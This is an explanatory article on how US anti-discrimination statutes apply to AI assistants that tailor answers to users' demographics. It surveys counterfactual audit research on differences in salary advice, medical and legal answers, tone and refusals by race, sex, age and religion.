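# Anti-discrimination law and AI assistants that tailor answers to a user's demographics

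## What does anti-discrimination law forbid, and how does an assistant learn who its user is?

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and some other businesses from treating people worse because of traits such as race, sex, age or religion. In the United States, Congress built up this law sector by sector, from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 through the statutes of the 1960s and 1970s, and each statute has its own list of traits and its own setting. AI assistants, the chatbots that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, don't fit neatly under these statutes, which mostly concern decisions about jobs, loans and homes, because assistants mostly give advice and information. Assistants can still tailor that advice, which means changing it based on who the user is or seems to be. Much tailoring is useful, such as explaining a tax form at greater length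 to someone filing for the first time, but some may be unlawful.

Suppose two users, Anna and Daniel, have the same degree, eight years of marketing experience and an offer for the same job. Each asks an assistant what starting salary to request, and their messages differ only in the first name at the bottom. The assistant suggests $118,000 to Anna and $124,000 to Daniel.

The people and the figures are fictional, but the gap is realistic. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) put 80,000 such queries to four models, signalling gender only through names and pronouns. The models recommended salaries that were $5,820 higher for men on average. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) uses a similar set-up, in which a user asks for an opening figure before a job interview in Denver. An assistant can give the same person two different figures on two tries,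 so a single pair of answers would prove little, and the gap becomes interesting when it persists over many repetitions.

### The legal terms, applied to the salary question

A statute's protected characteristics are the traits on which it forbids discrimination. Sex is one in employment law, so a gap between Anna and Daniel raises a legal question if it follows from sex, but not if it follows from a professional certificate. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 or over, so it would not apply to their ages if Anna were 30 and Daniel 35.

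Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Anna's case fits if the assistant lowered the figure because her name marked her as a woman. The natural test is to change only the name and see whether the figure changes. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for older scoring software, people often understand the doctrine as a rule against using race or sex as an input. That reading is hard to apply to an assistant, whose input is free text that mixes names, pronouns and life stories.

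Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Suppose the assistant ignored sex and advised every user to ask for 10 percent more than their last salary. If women in the field earned less in their last jobs, they would on average be told to ask for less. Under the employment test in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but a claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. For salary advice, an obvious alternative is to start from market pay for the job instead of the user's last salary.

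A proxy is a neutral-looking variable that stands in for a protected characteristic because it correlates with it. Last salary, a career break, a spell of part-time work or a first name can each be a proxy for sex. Proxies make the line between the two doctrines hard to draw. If the model associates "Anna" with women and lowers the figure for that reason, it is basing the figure on sex, which it inferred from the name. If it lowers the figure for anyone with a career break, it may be relying on a real predictor of pay that mostly affects mothers.

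Proxies can also be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small, deliberately constructed case study, asked six models to match three short texts to three real people of known age. On the item where a young author had written formally, most of the models picked the wrong person and expressed confidence in the choice.

### Which statutes protect which traits

In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A separate statute covers age, according to *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967*, a page from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work. The credit statute, which the Justice Department reproduces on its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page, adds marital status and income from public assistance to these grounds.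 It also protects applicants who have exercised their consumer-credit rights in good faith, according to the U.S. Code (2011). The Fair Housing Act covers seven traits, according to *Housing Discrimination Under the Fair Housing Act*, a page from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

| Statute | Setting | Protected characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment, including employment agencies, unions and training programs | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin |
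| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) | Employment | Age, from 40 upward |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | Any aspect of a credit transaction | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age; also public-assistance income and good-faith use of credit rights |
| Fair Housing Act | Sale, rental, mortgages and other housing-related activity | Race, color, national origin, religion, sex, familial status, disability |
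| Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Making and enforcing contracts | Race |
| Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Listed public accommodations: lodging, restaurants, gas stations, entertainment venues | Race, color, religion, national origin |

No federal law bans discrimination across all consumer services. Title II of the Civil Rights Act looks closest to one, but it covers only a closed list of public accommodations (businesses open to the public) and leaves out sex and age, according to the text on the Justice Department's *Title II Of The Civil Rights Act (Public Accommodations)* page. The list dates from 1964 and does not include software or online services. Coverage is uneven even among physical businesses. *The Customer Caste*, an article in the California Law Review, gives the example of Walmart, which Title II covers where a store contains a Subway restaurant.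 Title II does not cover banks or airplanes.

Section 1981 covers any business with which a customer can form a contract, including airlines and retail stores, but it prohibits only racial discrimination. *The Customer Caste* argues that most courts have misread both laws by letting businesses that admit and serve everyone give some customers inferior service. Disability has wider protection because the Americans with Disabilities Act extends to grocery stores, clothing stores and banks, as Justia's *Public Accommodations Laws* notes. State laws fill part of the remaining gap.

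Whether anti-discrimination law applies to the answer Anna gets depends largely on which assistant she asks. Title VII may apply if she asks the hiring company's own chatbot, because an employer is providing the answer. But a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot offered for any task, may answer her with no employer, lender or landlord involved.

### How identity reaches a model

When Anna sends her question, the software around the language model combines the instructions of the deployer (the business that offers the assistant), any stored notes about her, the conversation so far and the new message into one text document. The model generates a reply to the whole document. Any part of it can contain a cue, meaning a signal that indicates a demographic group to the model, and the procedure does not separate cues that are relevant to the question from those that are not.

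An assistant learns who its user is most directly when the user says so, as in "I'm a 52-year-old woman returning to work". *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5 percent of them.

Stored memory lets an assistant use such facts in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. It may also use the name on the account. ChatGPT sometimes shows sources below a reply, but OpenAI warns that they may not include every factor that shaped the answer. When Anna asked about salary, the assistant may therefore have known her sex from an unrelated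 conversation months earlier.

An assistant can get names from memory, account details and pasted documents such as résumés. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), reported that in 2024 ChatGPT had access to a user's name in roughly 15 percent of that user's chats. A name is only a statistical cue to demographic traits. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used names from North Carolina's voter rolls for which at least 90 percent of bearers shared the relevant trait, and many real names would not meet that threshold.

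Dialect and style can reveal a user's demographics even when the user doesn't state them. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) write that models are increasingly able to infer an author's identity from patterns as subtle as the choice of a few words. Earlier conversations provide more examples of the user's writing and show which topics they discuss. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users described themselves and asked a model to guess their demographics from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the signal for country and gender was present in the first 5 percent of a user's history.

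Those guesses relied on stereotypes. The model associated technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans, so it misidentified half of the women as men and placed no user aged 45 or above in the right age bracket. In the salary example, a woman whose history is full of programming questions might well get Daniel's figure. But Zaman and Garimella explicitly asked the model to guess. An assistant answering a salary question has no such instruction, so their results don't show whether an unstated guess would affect its answer. *DAIQ* (2025) tests whether models infer an author's demographics from a question alone, and raises the possibility that such guesses affect tone, length, content and follow-up suggestions in deployed systems.

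Finally, an assistant can learn about its user from the deployer or the provider. A deployer can include a customer's age or sex in the instructions that precede the conversation, which the user normally never sees. A provider can also infer traits itself. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as general topics, times of day and the age of the account. The system can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. This inference has a declared purpose, whereas in most of the other cases nobody decided that the cue should affect the answer.

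The ways an assistant can learn who its user is differ in effect and realism. Weeber and colleagues compared six kinds of cue across seven models and found that explicit labels produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did, though labels are also among the less natural cues. They consider real conversation history the most realistic cue, because it is present for every message after the first.

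### Fairness to the user and fairness to the people a system ranks

Anna's complaint is about an answer she requested herself, so it concerns what Eloundou and colleagues call first-person fairness, which is fairness toward the person talking to the system. Third-person fairness concerns people whom a system ranks or scores for somebody else. It would apply if the employer pasted Anna's and Daniel's applications into the same assistant and asked whom to hire or what to offer each of them.

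Most of the law and research on algorithmic fairness developed around the third-person case, largely for practical reasons. A screening tool or credit model makes what Zollo and colleagues call allocative decisions, which determine who gets an interview or a loan. An investigator can count the outcomes for each group, compare the rates and ask the business to justify the difference. Common measures such as statistical parity, which compares how often each group receives the favorable outcome, require a decision of that kind. A chat reply often has no such outcome. Anna can ignore the assistant and ask for $130,000, and if she asks for $118,000, the advice leads to the loss only through her own choice.

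That intervening choice weakens the legal analogy, but the harm can still be real. Born and colleagues argue that AI can reproduce inequality by advising identical people to pursue different opportunities, as well as by allocating opportunities differently. Their experiments measured the advice but not what people did with it.

Some systems fall in between. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, opens with the federal government's 2022 suit against Meta. According to the complaint, Meta's algorithms made Black Facebook users more likely to see ads for homes in mostly Black zip codes, and white users more likely to see ads for homes in mostly white ones. These people were using the service, and no one had refused them a home, but they were allegedly shown different options. Their position is closer to Anna's than a rejected loan applicant's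 is.

### Four ways an answer can differ

The salary gap is a difference in facts or recommendations. Kearney and colleagues report such differences in answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and pay. Differences in facts are easier to judge. If a symptom calls for a doctor regardless of the patient's race, an answer that varies with race is wrong for some patients. A salary request has no single correct value, and a provider might defend the lower figure as a realistic forecast of what employers offer women. But Anna asked what to request, and answering with a forecast based on past discrimination amounts to telling her to accept that discrimination.

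A difference in quality is harder for the user to notice. Daniel might get a worked calculation with market data, while Anna gets a vague paragraph that ends in the same number. Differences in software can also be hard to notice, since few users inspect the code they receive. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), changing only the user's age or gender altered the interface design, content and code structure of generated programs, and some of these choices often went unnoticed. Such differences do not necessarily make the code worse. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found generally small but systematic effects, which it distinguishes from deliberate, relevant adaptation such as matching the depth of an explanation to the user's experience. In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues found no significant gap by gender or race in the accuracy or clarity of ChatGPT's answers.

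Tone covers warmth, formality and simplicity of language. The same OpenAI study found friendlier and simpler wording slightly more often for users with female-associated names. A warmer greeting alone does Anna no harm that a court could easily put a value on. But if a simpler answer leaves out the part about stock options, the difference becomes one of quality.

In a refusal, the assistant answers one user but not another. It might name a figure for Daniel and tell Anna to consult a career adviser. Refusals are the easiest of the four to count, and the most similar to turning away a customer, which civil rights law was originally written to prevent. OpenAI now openly restricts some answers by age. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version with stronger protections, including limits on sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, for users who say they are between 13 and 17 or whom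 the system estimates to be under 18. These users get it automatically, and an adult whom the system misjudges can restore full access with a selfie or an identity document. None of the six statutes in the table appears to forbid this, because the ADEA protects workers aged 40 and over, ECOA's age rule concerns credit, and Title II does not cover age.

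## Do assistants answer people differently because of race, sex, age or religion?

Researchers have found that assistants sometimes give a different salary figure, different medical advice or a message with a different tone when the user's apparent race, sex or age changes. Most of the measured differences are small, and some favor women or minority groups. In a large test of pain treatment in November 2026, researchers found no reliable difference by the patient's race or sex.

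### How a counterfactual audit works

The usual method is the counterfactual audit, which changes only the demographic cue in otherwise identical prompts and compares the answers. The method comes from experiments on human employers. Eloundou and colleagues recount a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

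Haim, Salinas and Nyarko applied the design to advice from language models in *What's in a Name?* (2024), asking for advice that involved a named person. The advice put names associated with women and racial minorities at a disadvantage across 42 prompt templates, and Black women's names fared worst, according to the summary by Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

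An audit of the salary question from the previous section would go as follows:

1. Write a set of questions and decide what to measure in the answers, here the recommended salary.
2. Make two copies of each question that differ only in the cue, so that one comes from Anna and the other from Daniel.
3. Send each copy to the model many times.
4. Average the answers to each copy, subtract Daniel's average from Anna's, and average these differences over all the questions.
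5. Check whether the result is larger than the variation that appears when nothing in the prompt changes.

The fourth step gives the average difference, Δ:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ [ȳᵢ(Anna) − ȳᵢ(Daniel)], summed over the questions i = 1 to n

Here n is the number of questions, and ȳᵢ(Anna) is the average outcome over the repeated answers to question i when the name is Anna. Suppose the auditor asks about three jobs, 20 times for each name, and gets these invented averages:

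| Job | Anna | Daniel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing manager | $118,000 | $124,000 | −$6,000 |
| Accountant | $91,000 | $92,000 | −$1,000 |
| Nurse | $85,000 | $84,000 | +$1,000 |

The differences add up to −$6,000, so Δ is −$2,000. On average the model recommends $2,000 less to Anna.

That gap means little until the auditor knows how much the answers vary on their own. If a second batch of Daniel's questions produced an average $1,800 away from the first, a $2,000 gap would be weak evidence of bias. Young and Matthews call this background variation the noise floor, and it can be high. One model they tested, Ministral 3, gave different pain ratings in 35 percent of the pairs of answers to an identical prompt. An auditor who had not measured the noise floor might change the patient's race, see 35 percent of the ratings change, and report a serious bias where there was none.

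Large audits also produce false alarms. At the usual 5 percent threshold, an auditor who makes 100 comparisons should expect about five statistically significant results even if the cue has no effect. Careful auditors therefore apply a stricter standard as the number of comparisons grows.

An average can also hide differences that cancel out. The nurse question in the table favored Anna, and with more questions like it, Δ could be zero even though the name affected every answer. Some audits therefore report both how often the answers differ and whether the differences add up in one direction.

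### Facts and recommendations

Kearney and colleagues measured both across five subjects: medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. They used real conversations rather than names, taking 8,011 exchanges between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The conversations came from PRISM, a public collection that also records each participant's gender, ethnicity, age and religion. The researchers placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it, and gave every combination to two open models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

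The new questions asked for a yes or no, or for a single figure if they were about salaries. The researchers wrote them so that the user's identity should not affect the answer. For example, the benefit questions included all the facts relevant to eligibility, and a doctor confirmed that the right advice about each symptom did not depend on the patient's demographics.

In some subjects, both models' answers differed significantly between Black and White users, and between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce a significant difference on only about 5 percent of questions. For non-binary users, the share of questions with significant differences was around 10 to 20 percent. But a difference here means that the probability of a "yes" shifted, and a small shift would often leave the user with the same answer.

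The differences added up to a consistent direction less often, and the direction varied by subject:

| Subject | Ethnicity, compared with White users | Gender, compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Lower figures for non-White users and users of mixed ethnicity | Higher figures for women (Llama3) and for non-binary users (Qwen3) |
| Medicine | Most non-White groups more likely to hear that they should seek care, users of mixed ethnicity less likely | Non-binary users less likely to hear that they should seek care (Qwen3) |
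| Law | Answers more favorable to Black users and less favorable to users of mixed ethnicity (Qwen3 only) | Answers more favorable to women and non-binary users (Llama3) |
| Government benefits | Weaker and less consistent than the gender gap | Women and non-binary users less likely to hear that they qualify |
| Politics | More liberal answers to Hispanic users, more conservative answers to Black users | More liberal answers to women and non-binary users |

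The benefits result is the clearest disadvantage for women, since eligibility did not depend on gender and both models showed the same pattern. The salary gaps were small. The largest was just over $400, far below the advantage for men that Born and colleagues found, and Llama3's gender gap favored women.

It is harder to say who gained from the medical answers. Advice to see a doctor protects a user whose symptom is serious but wastes time and money if it isn't. Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent across groups, not whether they were correct.

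The two models tended to favor the same groups in medicine and politics, with a correlation between their biases of 0.68 in medicine and 0.81 in politics. In law the correlation was −0.52, so groups that got more favorable answers from one model tended to get less favorable answers from the other. A business that switched models could therefore reverse a gap without knowing it existed.

These results come from realistic conversations, which differed in topic and opinion as well as in who wrote them, so the test did not change one cue while holding everything else fixed. Some participants may have stated their identity outright. Many of the conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial subject, as PRISM's organizers had requested, so a liberal answer about climate change might follow from views the user had just expressed rather than from the user's gender. The researchers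 controlled for the type of conversation, but that doesn't remove differences in what people said.

The results for Black users need particular care in an American legal setting because they are weak evidence of how the models would answer Black Americans. The vast majority of Black participants in PRISM were from Africa, and the vast majority of participants from Africa were Black, so the data can't separate race from place of birth. The rates of difference in medicine and law are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because for those two subjects the researchers kept the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence can most easily change the answer.

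Young and Matthews ran a stricter experiment on pain treatment, where bias would be unsurprising. Doctors in the United States give minority patients less pain treatment than non-Hispanic White patients. In one study that Young and Matthews cite, half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. A model trained on this medical system's records and writing could repeat the pattern, as older models did. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender on Q-Pain, a public set of pain cases written by a clinician.

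In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models on 50 Q-Pain cases and six of their own. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. Some ran under more than one setting, such as with extended reasoning on and off, so the study covered 24 configurations and collected 58,080 answers. Each case appeared with eight patients, covering four races and two sexes. One version of the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, and in the other the main cue to them was a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment, and the researchers compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man with the same case.

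None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points. Six comparisons were significant under a less strict correction, applied within a single configuration. All six showed a higher pain rating or more opioid treatment for Black patients, which is the reverse of the human disparity. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

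The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. A few differences in opioid offers could still be larger than 10 percentage points. In an initial study of four small open models, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patient, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6 percent with one small model to 93 percent with another.

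The study also shows how a single name can skew an audit. Google's Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of the gap came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men. The gap almost disappeared when the other groups were compared only with the second name, Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker could have reported a bias against White men.

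This null result does not contradict Kearney and colleagues. Young and Matthews tested third-person fairness by having the model act as a physician and varying the identity of the patient it assessed. They also used one short prompt and asked for a fixed set of fields in reply. A woman who describes her own pain to an assistant after a long conversation gives it many more cues and asks for a different kind of answer.

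### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Many requests, such as those for a story, a career idea or a restaurant, have no yes-or-no answer, and the user's demographic group can influence the suggestion without making it wrong. Eloundou and colleagues studied such requests at OpenAI in 2024, using real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, explains that names are relevant because they often carry cultural, gender and racial associations.

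The researchers took the first message of a stored chat and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name. They used only the first message because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. They then used a second language model to judge whether a pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Some pairs reinforce a stereotype by chance and others reverse it, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversals from the rate of reinforcing pairs.

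These effects can be unstable. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of the two meanings in the responses changed sharply depending on whether the stored name was Ashley or Anthony. The difference vanished when the researchers replaced "5" with "some".

Across six models and millions of chats, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs of responses to random English prompts. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, averaged above 2 percent. Every other model stayed below 1 percent on all 66 tasks the researchers examined, which covered only about a third of prompts.

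The rates were generally lower for race than for gender. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, because a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. The racial figures are also less certain, because the second model's judgments matched those of human raters closely on gender but only weakly on race. It may have missed racial stereotypes that people would notice, or flagged some that they would not. Gender stereotypes were most common in comparisons of White-sounding male and female names and least common in comparisons of Asian-sounding ones.

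The biases were roughly 3 to 12 times larger before the stage of training in which developers use feedback to steer a model toward preferred answers. The low rates in the finished products therefore depend on developers' choices, and they can't be assumed for a model that has had less of this training.

All of this describes models from 2024 and earlier. OpenAI has since used a narrower test. The system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report that accompanies the model, describes conversations in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." OpenAI uses an older model, GPT-4o, to rate the harmful differences between the replies. It chose the more than 600 prompts in the test because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI also ran a first-person fairness evaluation on GPT-5.5.

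The newer test is useful for comparing models, but it covers less than the 2024 study did. It compares only male and female names, so it doesn't measure differences by race. It also uses prompts that exposed an old model's weaknesses, and a new model may have different ones. OpenAI divides the score by ten because it considers the prompts ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so the published figure only estimates bias in normal use.

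In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban and colleagues (2025) asked popular chatbots for recommendations after revealing the user's racial identity, either explicitly or through indirect hints. For four American racial groups, the recommendations followed stereotypes in both cases. When asked for their reasons, the chatbots did not acknowledge the role of the user's identity. A user who suspects that race affected a recommendation therefore can't find out by asking the assistant, and would need to compare the answer with those other users receive.

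Dialect may matter less than other cues when users ask where to study or live. Kearney and colleagues review work that found no significant difference between the universities and places to live recommended to users of African American Vernacular English and those recommended to users of standard English.

### Quality

The best evidence on the quality of answers in everyday chats comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT and detected no difference. When they compared Black-sounding and White-sounding names, they matched the names by gender so that gender differences would not be mistaken for racial ones.

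That finding covers only names, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names can't capture differences in how groups write or what they ask about. According to Kearney and colleagues, however, earlier research found that models performed significantly worse or showed consistent bias on tasks involving African American Vernacular English, including logical and mathematical reasoning. A user who writes in that dialect could therefore get weaker answers, even if the user's name has no effect.

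Medical exam questions provide another measure of quality because they have correct answers. Young and Matthews describe FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 paired questions on which twelve models' accuracy differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. They also cite Purkayastha and colleagues, who found that adding demographic information to such questions changed 20.3 percent of six models' answers.

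The second figure is hard to interpret unless we know how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. In another study that Young and Matthews cite, six models changed their chosen action in 2.5 to 23.7 percent of cases when researchers reran the same clinical prompt. A rate of 20.3 percent could therefore reflect a strong effect of demographics in a stable model or hardly any effect in an unstable one. Gaps in accuracy between groups are more informative, since random variation should produce errors at similar rates in every group.

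### Tone

Differences in tone are among the more consistent findings, although it is less clear that they harm anyone. Eloundou and colleagues found that the model used slightly friendlier and simpler wording for users with female-associated names. When users asked for a story, it also tended to give the main character the user's gender. The study used a language model to look for such differences, and human raters did not see some of the differences it reported.

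*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) tested what models write when told to address a particular group. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 each wrote short messages about energy and climate change for men and women in four age bands. Half of the task was to promote fossil fuels and half was to promote clean energy. The main experiment also specified a theme, such as patriotism or the economy, and a US region, and produced 1,320 messages.

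All three models used more confident language when writing for men than for women. Islam measured confidence by counting words of certainty such as "will" and "must" against hedges such as "might" and "could", on a scale from −1 (only hedges) to 1 (only certainty). GPT-4o averaged −0.06 in messages for men and −0.19 in those for women. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 also scored significantly higher for men on a broader index of persuasive wording, which also counted commands and verbs that suggest control. Mistral's difference on this index was too small to distinguish from chance.

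Other results did not fit a pattern of stronger messages for men. Mistral used more commands in messages for women, and Llama-3.3 wrote to women more formally. All three models used far more words of warmth, such as "kind" and "caring", in messages for people aged 65 and over. But that result came from an earlier stage of the experiment with only 48 messages, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

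Islam's study measured the wording of the messages and not their effect on readers, so it doesn't show that the messages for men would persuade more people. The models were told who the audience was, rather than guessing, and were asked for a message to suit it, so some difference in wording was unavoidable. The findings matter most for a deployer that includes a customer's age or sex in its instructions. A bank or insurer that did this and asked only for a suitable message could describe the same product confidently to men and tentatively to women.

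### Refusals

There is little evidence on whether assistants refuse some groups more often than others, partly because researchers often make the model choose from a fixed set of answers so that the results are easy to count. Kearney and colleagues excluded questions when a model was unlikely to begin its answer with yes or no, although they report that this was rare. If a model had told some users to consult a lawyer and answered others directly, their results would have shown little of that difference.

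Young and Matthews tested whether invalid answers depended on the patient's identity and found no sign that they did. But only 70 of their 58,080 answers were invalid, so the test would have detected only a large imbalance. Most of the 70 also weren't refusals, because the model had reached its length limit before giving an answer. The clearest case of unequal refusal is still OpenAI's publicly announced restrictions for users it believes are under 18.

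### Age, religion and stored memory

Most audits study sex and race, which first names convey more readily than age or religion. Kearney and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how models treat older users. The models were significantly less likely to advise older users to see a doctor for the same symptoms. They also recommended lower starting salaries to older users with the same qualifications, and gave them more politically conservative answers to factual questions. The comparison held gender and ethnicity constant, but the content of the conversations could still explain the gaps, for example if older participants wrote about different subjects.

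The evidence on religion is much weaker. Kearney and colleagues list religion, age and region among the traits to which both models were particularly sensitive. For some of these traits, the answers differed on at least half the questions in some subjects. But unlike most of their other comparisons, the one for religion did not control for age, gender or ethnicity, only for the type of conversation. If the Muslim participants in PRISM were younger than the Christian participants, or came from different countries, age or national origin could explain a gap between the two groups. A court would need to know which trait was responsible, because the statutes treat these traits differently.

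Some users suspect that religion affects how assistants treat them. Eloundou and colleagues cite a survey in which Muslim participants assumed their name was among the main reasons a model might assess them unfairly. The Eloundou study can't confirm or rule out that concern because it compared names only by gender and by four racial groups.

Stored memory is the least tested of the three, although many cues now reach assistants this way. Eloundou and colleagues varied one remembered fact, the user's first name. They did not test stored notes that the user is 67, uses a wheelchair or attends a mosque, which would reveal a protected characteristic far more clearly than a name does. Kearney and colleagues came closer to a real history by placing a whole conversation before each question, but those conversations averaged only 3.4 turns. An assistant with memory may draw on months of chats and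 select the parts that seem relevant. Outside researchers can now test stored memory more directly, because Eloundou and colleagues published the format in which OpenAI's models receive a user's standing instructions. An auditor can use that format to write two profiles that differ only in religion or age, and send each with the same question.

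## How much do these audits prove?

A counterfactual audit can show that a demographic cue changed one model's answers to one set of questions. It is weaker evidence that the model disadvantages a whole group, and even weaker evidence that a particular user was disadvantaged. The size and even the direction of a measured gap can depend on how the auditor signals identity, and many bias tests don't measure what a court would have to decide.

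### One group, several cues

Most audits signal race or sex in one way and treat the result as a finding about the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether that is safe. They expanded Kearney and colleagues' questions about health, salaries and law into 14.8 million prompts for three models: GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The prompts used four types of cue:

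- a first name in a memory note, such as Tyrone
- the question itself, rewritten in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), as a cue for race only
- an earlier conversation by someone from the group
- an explicit label in a memory note, such as "Black male"

The researchers also asked each question with no cue, so they could measure how far each cue shifted the answer. They then checked whether two cues shifted the same questions in the same way. The invented figures below show how this works for salary advice.

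| Job | Shift with a Black-associated name | Shift with a White-associated name | Shift with AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | +$2,000 | +$2,200 | −$500 |
| Nurse | −$1,000 | −$800 | −$1,500 |
| Accountant | +$500 | +$700 | −$2,500 |

The two name columns rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between the Black-associated name and AAVE is only 0.5, although both cues are meant to signal the same group. But a high correlation does not rule out bias. In this table the White-associated name gets $200 more for every job, and the correlation is still 1 because a constant gap does not affect it.

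In the real data, the correlation between answers to Black and White users averaged about 0.98 when the cue was the same. The correlation between answers to users of the same race averaged about 0.66 when the type of cue differed. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the race it was meant to signal. Different lists of names gave almost identical results (about 0.99), while AAVE had the weakest correlation with the other cues (about 0.49).

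Weeber and colleagues also found that the choice of cue can change a study's conclusions about bias. They report that cues are highly correlated overall, but this need not contradict that finding. They compared the answers themselves, not how much each cue changed the answer given without one. A question that nearly always gets a "yes" will get one under every cue, which raises the correlation.

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias directly by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so 1 means parity. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the ratio ranged from 0.959 with one cue to 1.024 with another. An auditor could therefore report that the model was about 4 percent less likely to give Black users a favorable answer, or about 2 percent more likely, depending on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues put the ratio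 on opposite sides of parity, and the difference between them was statistically significant. The same was true of gender.

An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. Most of these disagreements involve small gaps, since every ratio for race lay between 0.92 and 1.08.

The results are inconsistent partly because some cues barely signal race to the model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3 percent of prompts with an explicit label, but in only 9.7 percent of those written in AAVE and under 1 percent of those with an earlier conversation. Cues also change other features of the prompt. An earlier conversation makes it much longer, and AAVE changes its grammar. The prompt's reading level helped predict the answer in all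 nine combinations.

The model's guess about a user's race often affected its answers more than the race the researchers meant to signal. After accounting for the question, the intended race and the reading level, the researchers found that GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black.

### A preregistered test with names

A question's format might also change the result. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They chose their main test before collecting data and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models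 gave each application a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a rank among four applicants. Only the applicants' names signaled race and gender.

None of the study's 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reversal did not appear either. In hiring, applications with Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White-associated names, about half the advantage in the charity study.

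The largest measured effect came from the order of the list. The first applicant gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data can't establish that order mattered more. Position in the list rivaled the demographic effects, but Young and Matthews's summary of the study attributes this to the choice between rating and ranking.

The null result is strongest for hiring, where the data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study. They don't rule it out for lending or triage. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. It recovered the larger gaps reliably but not the two smallest.

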